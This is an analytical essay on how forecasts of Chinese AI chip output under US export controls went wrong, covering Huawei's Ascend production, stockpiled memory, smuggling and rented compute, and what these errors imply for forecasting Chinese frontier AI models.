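# What errors in forecasting Chinese chips imply for forecasting China's frontier AI

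## The question and the background it needs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Analysts, officials and executives have tried to predict how far Chinese chipmakers would get under these export controls. A common reading of their record is that they underestimated the chipmakers, and many people infer that experts are probably underestimating Chinese AI models too.

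DeepSeek gave that step much of its appeal. In January 2025 this Chinese laboratory, then less than two years old, released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Days later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the episode in early 2025 in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He found that DeepSeek's performance and cost were in line with existing trends, and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. He also quoted, with approval, a warning from Gerard DiPippo of RAND that policymakers should not be surprised when China keeps catching up in critical technologies.

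Such a broad warning covers both chips and models, and an inference from one to the other could hold for two reasons. If China has more chips than forecasters expected, its models might also be better than they expected. Or the same forecasters might underestimate Chinese engineering in general, in which case their record on chips would serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used as the starting point for a forecast about a new one. The first, causal argument is easier to test because each step in the chain can be examined separately.

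### The chain from factory to model

The chain has four links: factory output, usable compute, models and measured lag. Compute means the computing power available for or used in training and running AI models. It comes from the working chips that Chinese factories make and the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle or rent. Developers combine compute with algorithms and data to build models, and evaluators measure how far those models trail American ones.

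An error in a chip forecast can lead to a smaller or larger error in a compute forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects Chinese developers to gain 100 units of compute in a year, 25 of them from domestic chips, but domestic chips provide 50. The chip forecast was too low by a factor of two, but total compute grew by 125 units, so the compute forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.25. A forecaster who underestimates both the number of chips and the power of each chip by half, however, will underestimate their combined compute by a factor of four.

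A forecast of China's frontier AI can be wrong even when the chip forecast behind it is exact. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, can improve a Chinese model without more chips. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and CSIS considered the evidence quite strong. Pass-through is how much a change in chip supply or compute changes the lag of Chinese models. The inference from chips to models is stronger when pass-through is larger.

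### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die, or processor die, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and consists of stacked memory dies, linked to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Without HBM, the processor sits idle, waiting for data. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

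The Ascend 950, the 2026 AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, shows how much memory matters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. One version's memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, probably because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was so scarce. Huawei reserves the other version, whose memory moves 4 terabytes per second, for work that depends on fast memory.

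A process node, such as 7 nm, is a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number generally means more transistors fit on the same area, though the number is a label and doesn't measure any one part. According to Epoch AI, the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

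Lithography explains most of that difference. Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and the finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls have kept them all out of China. SMIC therefore uses older deep ultraviolet machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs and the risk of defects. SMIC has still made 7 nm chips this way since July 2021. Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

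How many good chips come out is a separate matter. CSIS worked through a hypothetical case in which SMIC devotes all of a planned 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which dies are cut) a month to Huawei's Ascend 910C:

- At about 80 dies per wafer, 50,000 wafers carry 4 million dies.
- At a yield of 20 percent, the share of dies that work fully, 800,000 remain.
- Each 910C needs two dies, so these make 400,000 chips.
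- About 75 percent survive packaging, which leaves 300,000 a month, provided that Huawei has the HBM to go with them.

At the time, the Financial Times had reported a yield of roughly 40 percent, but CSIS's industry sources insisted it was 20 percent. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers could therefore have been wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two. But if HBM is the scarce part, extra dies add no finished chips, so an error in the wafer count doesn't affect the estimate of finished chips.

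A count of Huawei's chips does not measure indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips, components and machines with Chinese ones. Huawei's 910C, for example, contained processor dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites.

The H100-equivalent allows comparison of AI chips of different power by expressing their processing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would therefore produce about four times as many chips as Huawei, with about 25 times the total compute. This comparison leaves out memory, networking and software, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software puts it further behind in practice.

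### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's parameters by passing huge amounts of data through it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and they lose time whenever they wait for one another. Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests, and that work can be split among far smaller groups of chips.

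Huawei's Ascend chips seem better suited to inference than to training. According to CSIS, DeepSeek reportedly found them unattractive for training, while a 910C delivered roughly 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference. A larger supply of Ascends than expected would therefore help developers serve more users before it helped them do larger training runs. It could still help training indirectly, since a developer that runs its models on Ascends can keep its Nvidia chips for training.

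Published training costs also need careful reading. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, but that covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it. Physical compute is also only part of the input. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and both are growing. CSIS cites estimates that computing resources grow 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together increase effective compute 13.8-fold a year.

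### US export controls, 2022 to 2025

The United States had restricted individual Chinese firms before 2022, and in 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022 it moved to controls on whole classes of technology. Most of the steps in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the description of the Foundry Rule comes from CSIS, and the last row comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

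| Date | US action | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on top AI chips, on advanced chipmaking equipment and on help from US persons | Loss of Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of US tools and staff for advanced factories |
| October 2023 | Revised chip thresholds; more detailed equipment controls | Loss of the A800 and H800, Nvidia's substitutes for China |
| December 2024 | Country-wide controls on HBM and advanced packaging equipment; 140 more entities on the restricted list | Loss of advanced foreign HBM sold separately |
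| January 2025 | Foundry Rule; AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan | Loss of TSMC production through shell companies; planned limits on compute in third countries |
| Spring 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20; repeal of the Diffusion Rule; warning against use of Huawei's Ascend chips | Loss of the H20; end of the planned third-country limits |
| July–August 2025 | Approval of H20 and AMD MI308 sales, with 15 percent of proceeds for the US government | Renewed access to both chips |
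| September 2025 | 23 more Chinese entities on the list; end of special authorization for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China from December 31 | Harder access to US equipment for those firms and plants |
| December 2025 | Approval of Nvidia's H200 for selected customers, with a 25 percent fee | Access to a far stronger chip than the H20 |

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the strategy as a sequence in which Washington blocked the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components of the tools. This order reflects the logic of the controls more than their history, because the October 2022 rules already covered all three. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced those rules. For logic chips, the equipment controls applied to factories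 working at 16 or 14 nm and below.

Many of the later changes to the controls fixed gaps in the 2022 rule. That rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia lowered the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept most of the processing power, and legally sold the new chips, the A800 and H800, for a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The model that seemed to show in early 2025 that the controls had failed was therefore trained on chips that the US government had barred Nvidia from selling to China more than a year earlier.

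Delays in the later rules also gave Huawei time to acquire memory and chips. News of the HBM ban leaked in August 2024, about four months before the ban, and CSIS's sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of production. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had already made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies by the time of the Foundry Rule.

By the end of 2025, the US had partly reversed its tightening of chip export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one it could export to China under the January 2025 rules, and 3.54 times once the H200 became exportable. These ratios compare single chips and do not measure how many China would get. Permission to sell also does not guarantee sales. After the H20 was approved for export, Chinese regulators raised security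 concerns about it. A forecast of Chinese compute made in 2023 or 2024 was therefore partly a forecast of American policy, and it could fail for reasons unrelated to Chinese engineering.

### Lag, score gap and signed error

Two measures describe the distance between Chinese and American models. The lag is the number of months since US models first reached the level a Chinese model has now. The score gap is the difference in benchmark points between the best US model and the best Chinese model on the same day. The points may come from one test or from a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

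Suppose that on October 1 the best US model scores 70 and the best Chinese model scores 60. A US model first reached 60 on March 1, so the score gap is 10 points and the lag is seven months. On November 1 a US company releases a model that scores 80, and the best Chinese model still scores 60. The score gap has doubled to 20 points, while the lag has grown by one month, to eight.

Comparing forecasts of chips, compute and lag takes a common scale for their errors. The signed error is the natural logarithm of the ratio between outcome and forecast, arranged so that a positive value always means China did better than forecast:

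- For chips, compute or scores: signed error = ln(outcome ÷ forecast)
- For lag: signed error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

If the forecast is 100 chips and the outcome is 200, the error is ln(200/100) = 0.69. If the forecast lag is 12 months and the actual lag is 6, the error is also 0.69, because the ratio is inverted for lags so that a positive error always means China did better than forecast. With logarithms, outcomes of double and half the forecast give errors of equal size, +0.69 and −0.69, whereas the percentage errors would be +100% and −50%.

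Signed errors also add when quantities are multiplied. If a country makes twice as many chips as forecast (+0.69) and each is 30 percent weaker than forecast (−0.36), the error for compute is about +0.34. When quantities are summed, an error in one of them produces a smaller error in the total. In the earlier example, domestic chips supplied 50 units instead of 25, so the error was 0.69 for domestic chips but ln 1.25, or 0.22, for total compute.

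### Targets, predictions and arguments

People often score three kinds of statement together, even though they were made for different purposes. Official targets are the easiest to find. In 2014 the Chinese government set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Governments set such goals to direct money and effort, so a missed target is poor evidence that anyone forecast badly. Company goals serve much the same purpose. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 firms toward more than 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS calls this a prediction, but it reads more like a pledge.

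An analyst making a prediction tries to state what will happen, ideally with a method and a range. For example, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up what it could make with each source of memory. Even at the extremes of the estimate's ranges, Huawei's compute reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's. Anyone can later check such a figure and compute its signed error.

Claims made to support or oppose a policy are harder to score. The chief executive of ASML, which sells EUV machines, said that without them "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West". CSIS uses the remark to argue that export controls can work. The law professor Angela Zhang, however, argued that the controls had inadvertently spurred Chinese innovation. CSIS replied that AI firms everywhere were already pursuing efficiency, and that the proper comparison is with how far China would have come without any controls.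 Nobody can observe that alternative, so data on chip production can't settle the argument.

China will tend to look like a disappointment if the sample is heavy with ambitious Chinese targets, and like a surprise if it is heavy with confident defenses of the controls. Statements have to be sorted individually rather than by author, because the same source can contain several kinds. One CSIS paper reports SMIC's production plans, predicts that Huawei will have millions of AI chips within a year or two, and urges Washington to enforce its controls.

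## What chip forecasts got wrong, and in which direction

Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips is the clearest test of whether experts underestimate China's chipmakers, because several experts forecast it before the year ended. Their forecasts ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000, so the lowest forecast was too low by a factor of four and the highest was almost exactly right.

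### Forecasts of Huawei's output

The lowest forecast came from the US government. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He was responding to lawmakers' concern that China was gaining ground, but he also warned them against "a false sense of security".

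Higher figures were already public. In May, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) carried a forecast by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and rejected the 200,000 figure outright. But they expected production to collapse in 2026, because Huawei would use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and Chinese factories would make only enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C chips.

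*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, came out in December 2025, when the year was almost over. McGuire's median case for 2025 was 400,000. He also tried 800,000, which he called very aggressive and double the highest public estimates. But Mizuho had published an estimate of 700,000 seven months earlier, and SemiAnalysis had published one of 805,000, close to his extreme scenario, three months earlier. McGuire credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but in the firm's September report a figure of that size applies to 2026.

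For 2025, the table includes forecasts of total Ascend output that have a known author and date, whether or not they were accurate. For 2026, it uses Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million chips in place of the actual outcome, so those errors are provisional. The first and last rows concern technology, and their node names and dates don't give a meaningful ratio.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Status |
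|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US government (policy aim) | China's most advanced chipmaking back to before 14 nm | 7 nm phone chip in August 2023 | Positive, no ratio | Outcome observed |
| 2025 | Huawei (reported target) | 400,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | +0.69 | Outcome estimated |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | 700,000 in 2025 | About 800,000 | +0.13 | Outcome estimated |
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 in 2025 | About 800,000 | +1.39 | Outcome estimated, scope unclear |
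| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 in 2025 | About 800,000 | −0.01 | Outcome estimated, partly from this forecast |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 in 2026, without smuggling | 1.5 million | +1.61 to +1.79 | Open |
| December 2025 | McGuire, median case | 400,000 in 2025; 1 million in 2026 | About 800,000; 1.5 million | +0.69; +0.41 | Outcome estimated; open |
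| December 2025 | McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 in 2025; 2 million in 2026 | About 800,000; 1.5 million | 0.00; −0.29 | Outcome estimated; open |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Chinese advanced lithography machines unlikely until after 2030 | None yet | None yet | Open |

### How well anyone knows the outcome

The 800,000 figure is also an estimate. Epoch AI combined other analysts' estimates, and for the 910C it relied most on SemiAnalysis, whose work was more detailed. SemiAnalysis's error of −0.01 is therefore measured largely against its own estimate. If the brokerage Bernstein is right that Huawei made 700,000, Kessler's error falls to +1.25, Mizuho's falls to zero, and SemiAnalysis's becomes −0.14.

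Two rough checks support a figure near 800,000. The Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to a Taiwanese account of the report, 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. That implies about 750,000 chips in 2025.

The other check is Huawei's AI processor revenue, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts at $7.5 billion for 2025. Spread over 800,000 chips, that is about $9,400 each, close to the roughly $8,500 that Epoch AI calculates for the main AI chip of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Spread over 200,000 chips, it is $37,500 each, nearly the price of Nvidia's far more powerful B300. The revenue may include servers as well as chips, which would lower both per-chip prices.

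Analysts disagree even about output in past years. For 2024, the Financial Times put output of the older 910B at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis and Bernstein put it at 450,000. These estimates differ by about a factor of two, which corresponds to a signed error of 0.69. Mizuho's error of +0.13 is well within that margin, and McGuire's +0.69 is at the edge of it. Kessler's +1.39 is hard to explain by poor measurement alone, provided he was counting the same chips.

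### Where the unexpected chips came from

Kessler's figure was 600,000 chips too low, and foreign parts can account for the whole shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that over 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 600,000 910Bs, which have one processor die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. Together these chips contain 1.9 million dies. If 75 to 80 percent of the chips survived packaging, Huawei needed 2.4 to 2.5 million dies. Patel and colleagues report that it received more than 2.9 million from TSMC.

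TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend of those two years, though they may not have. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected some of the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026. But McGuire thought it possible that SMIC had made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs. Because SMIC's share of the 2025 output is uncertain, that output is weak evidence about Chinese factories.

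Memory is a clearer case. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of the kind Huawei had stockpiled, and a 910B carries half as much. The 2025 output contained about 5.6 million stacks, and packaging losses would raise the number needed to about 7 million. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that China obtained from abroad. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM ban and its enforcement. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, had shipped very little HBM by September 2025, so Chinese memory can account for at most a small part of the year's output.

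Forecasters therefore missed largely because they misjudged stockpiles and smuggling. Domestic production had little to do with it, at least for memory. A better forecast was possible at the time. By early 2025, CSIS had reported the more than 2 million TSMC dies, enough for 750,000 910Cs if three quarters survived packaging. Combining that number with the known HBM stockpile would have produced a forecast close to the outcome.

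Epoch AI suggests that Kessler's figure of 200,000 may have covered only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. If so, his forecast was probably too high rather than too low, because so few Ascends in 2025 could have contained Chinese HBM. The press accounts don't include this limit. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, treats the figure as a ceiling on all Huawei Ascends. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarized the hearing, applies it to all of China's chip production. That wider reading adds about 110,000 Cambricon chips and raises the error to +1.52.

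Later forecasts need to distinguish stockpiles from production because Huawei can use a stockpile only once. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled HBM to run out in 2026. A forecaster who multiplied every later estimate by four to correct for the 2025 miss would be assuming that Huawei could build another such stockpile each year. Smuggling can continue, but nobody outside the trade can measure it well. Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled HBM on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

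### How Huawei designed around the memory shortage

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 depended on three assumptions: Huawei would have no foreign HBM left, nobody would smuggle in more, and Huawei could not usefully replace HBM with slower memory. Patel and colleagues considered cheaper types of memory, including LPDDR, the low-power kind common in phones, but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving users on a large scale.

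Huawei built the Ascend 950PR with slower memory, probably something close to LPDDR, which CXMT could already make in quantity. The memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, so Huawei aimed the chip at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt before writing an answer. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory holds it back less.

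Huawei also shrank the processor dies, from about 665 square millimeters each in the 910C to about 400. Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working dies out of SMIC. Yield falls exponentially as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die area. Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30 percent for the 910C. At the same defect density, a 400-square-millimeter die would have a yield of about 48 percent. A wafer also fits about 1.66 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would produce about 2.7 times as many good ones. Each 950 has only about five eighths of the 910C's processing power, so the gain in compute per wafer would be smaller, about 1.7 times. The calculation is only illustrative, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process that may have more or fewer defects.

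McGuire noted that Huawei's chips for 2026 would have less processing power than the 910C, and took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to produce advanced chips. Epoch AI's explanation also starts from SMIC's trouble with large dies, but the two accounts lead to different forecasts, because a company that accepts a weaker chip may be able to make many more of them.

In Epoch AI's supply model for 2026, the 950PR accounts for half of the 1.5 million chips, and only 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis had expected enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips that each needed more memory. Its forecast of Chinese HBM production was therefore about right or slightly too high. SemiAnalysis missed the substitute memory and the foreign HBM that Huawei still had or could obtain.

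The provisional error falls from +1.61 to +1.30 when measured in compute. A 950PR has about half the processing power of an H100. A 910C has about 0.8 times as much as an H100, so SemiAnalysis's upper figure of 300,000 910Cs is equivalent to 240,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100-equivalents.

The 950PR is better evidence of indigenization than the 2025 output. SMIC makes the processor dies, and the memory may well be Chinese. A forecaster who ruled out such a chip underestimated Chinese engineers, and could make the same mistake whenever Huawei finds another way around a missing part. But the 750,000 units are still a target. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year and that supply would fall short of demand.

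Some forecasters still expect less. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents that year, or 1 to 2 percent of US output. Epoch AI puts Huawei just below 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Part of the difference arises because US output also includes AI chips from designers other than Nvidia. The Institute's forecast is also quite uncertain, since the top of its range is more than twice the bottom.

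### Technical limits that broke and limits that held

The best-known surprise in Chinese chipmaking came in August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, less than a year after the United States imposed controls meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to before 14 nm. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the chip a legitimate breakthrough. SMIC's capabilities had improved despite the controls.

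By that time, though, it was already clear that SMIC could make 7 nm chips. It was selling them by July 2022 at the latest, three months before the controls. Those early chips were for mining cryptocurrency, and they are easier to make than phone processors because they don't need dense on-chip memory. It was still unclear whether SMIC could make complicated 7 nm chips in volume. After the launch, Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip, which suggests around 20 million processors.

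SMIC had been developing the process since at least early 2020, and for most of that time it could legally buy nearly all the equipment it needed. US rules adopted in December 2020 presumed denial of export licenses only for items "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below, and almost all of the equipment also works for older nodes. According to a Reuters count cited by CSIS, US officials approved 188 licenses, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs.

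The phone was therefore partly a surprise about access to foreign technology. But SMIC made the chip in China, and its engineers had become much better at using the machines they had. A forecaster could have underestimated both the imported equipment and the engineers' skill, and one phone isn't enough evidence to tell which error was larger.

Other limits have held. The October 2022 controls forced YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, to abandon plans for a 232-layer product, though CSIS thought this might be temporary. SMIC was still making 7 nm-class chips in 2026, five years after its first ones. A 2023 forecast that SMIC, without EUV machines, would not get beyond that class within three years would so far have been right.

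It is too early to judge forecasts about Chinese EUV machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect them until after 2030. The analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 thought China would need at least ten years, and perhaps as many as 50, to catch up with existing machines. News reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype, which may weaken the case for the longest estimates. But a laboratory prototype doesn't contradict a forecast about when factories will have machines that can print chips reliably, all day, at an acceptable cost.

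### Whether forecasters always underestimate China

Forecasts of China's chip production were too low or about right, and the large underestimates came from forecasters who paid too little attention to stockpiles or substitutes. On technical limits, China did more than forecasters expected by making 7 nm chips in volume, but the limits that depend on EUV lithography have held.

Huawei has a mixed record of meeting its targets. If the reports were correct, it made twice as many Ascends in 2025 as it had aimed for. The Ascend 920 was due in the second half of that year but is missing from Epoch AI's list of Huawei's chips for 2025 and 2026, though Huawei may have released it under another name. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the planned release of the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters, while conceding that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend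 roadmap forward again*). The new date is still a target, because Huawei has yet to deliver the chip.

The largest target is still far off. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, which would require growth of about 75 percent a year. Reaching only half of that target would give a signed error of −0.69 but still leave China with more than eight times its 2025 output. The self-sufficiency goals of Made in China 2025, the government's 2015 industrial plan, are even harder to use. They cover the whole chip industry, most of whose products are much simpler than an Ascend, so meeting or missing them would reveal little about AI chips.

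The record may also contain too many surprises. People remember the Mate 60 Pro because it contradicted expectations, but few remember that YMTC gave up a product. Choosing famous cases would therefore make forecasters look worse than they were. The 2025 output figures largely avoid this problem because they all concern one quantity in one year and include the forecasts that did well. Two other figures that Epoch AI cites fit the same pattern. Bernstein's 700,000 gives an error of +0.13, and Bloomberg's 300,000 for the 910C alone gives +0.69. None of these forecasts was far too high.

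The 2025 forecasts were all about the same event, Ascend output, so their errors aren't independent. If Samsung had stopped shipping HBM to China on the day Washington announced the ban, China would have had less than half as much foreign HBM, and the forecasts might all have been closer to the actual output or even too high. There are two clear events in which China did better than expected, the 7 nm phone chip and the 2025 Ascend output. Unbiased forecasts would be too low for both events a quarter of the time. YMTC's abandoned product is a case in which China did worse than expected.

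This evidence is too limited to show that forecasters generally underestimate China, or to justify raising every chip forecast by the same factor. Forecasts that leave out stockpiles, smuggling and substitute parts are probably too low, but those that include them, as Mizuho's and SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 seem to, need little correction.

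## Where Chinese developers get compute, and what happened when a source was closed

Chinese developers get only part of their compute from chips made in Chinese factories. The rest comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad. A forecaster could therefore predict factory output exactly and still misjudge developers' compute when Washington opens or closes one of these foreign sources.

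### Five sources of compute

The first two rows of the table overlap, because stockpiled memory ends up in domestic chips.

| Source | Newest estimate | Range or uncertainty | Part of a factory forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026, about 1.1 million from all Chinese firms | As low as 140,000–360,000 for Huawei | Yes |
| Stockpiled foreign memory | Enough for 280,000 Huawei chips at the start of 2026 | About 150,000–410,000 chips | Only if it counts finished chips |
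| Licensed Nvidia chips | About 1 million chips delivered in 2024 | For H200s in 2026, from none to more than Huawei's output | No |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | About 25,000 between April and July 2025 | Very rough | No |
| Rented chips abroad | One deal worth about 8,600 H100s for a year | National total unknown | No |

The figure for domestic chips is based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic production of AI compute, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers. The Institute for Progress expects only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in the same year, or roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents at about 2.3 H100s to a B300. Epoch AI's median is at least 2.4 times as high.

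The stockpile estimate is the number of HBM stacks Huawei received minus the number it used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks China had obtained from abroad, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Small errors in the inputs change this result considerably. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips, and if it received 90 percent, for 410,000.

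Licensed sales used to be far larger than domestic production. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, Epoch AI reported, while Huawei made 200,000 to 450,000 910Bs. Most of the Nvidia chips were versions weakened to stay under the export limits, so the million chips had less compute than a million H100s.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on exports of chips stronger than the H20. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents. Forecasters should count deliveries rather than approvals, because Beijing may discourage purchases that Washington allows, as it did with the H20. Each delivered H200 adds about one H100-equivalent. If deliveries reached a million again, this time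 in H200s, they would add more compute than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Estimates of smuggling are rougher still. Epoch AI thought smugglers had probably brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips by mid-2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* valued the banned chips that entered China between April and July 2025 at $1 billion. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of a B300, that is 25,000 chips. Smugglers may well have charged more, which would mean fewer chips.

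Some purchases were hard to classify. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses. The opening for such purchases appeared after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a license for any advanced chip meant for a company headquartered in China, even if it was going to another country. A bureau spokesperson said this requirement had been in place since 2023.

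Rented compute is the hardest to measure, because the chips never enter China and the customer never owns them, but one canceled deal gives a sense of scale. Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used for its own cost estimate, that would rent about 8,600 H100s for a year.

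Nvidia's output is so much larger than Huawei's that Chinese developers' access to even a small share of it matters. If they rented or smuggled 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026, they would gain as much compute as Huawei produces that year. Overlooking a few large data centers in Malaysia could therefore add as much error to an estimate of Chinese compute as months of refining SMIC's yield would remove.

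### How the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output works

Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could obtain, because it judged that memory limits production more than processor dies do. The compute column in the table is the number of chips multiplied by about 0.5 for the Ascend 950 and 0.8 for the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
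| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. Epoch AI checked that CXMT could supply memory for hundreds of thousands of such chips but didn't derive the figure from CXMT's output. The total closely matches the 1.5 million that the Wall Street Journal reported, but both numbers may come from Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears.

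The 430,000 is the 280,000 chips that the stockpile could still support plus 150,000 that depend on smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that smuggled memory went into 910Cs in 2025, which left an equal amount of the stockpile for 2026. It converted the two Samsung distributors' unusual revenue into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte and attributed 80 percent of that memory to Huawei. The same method produces the 80,000 chips in the last row.

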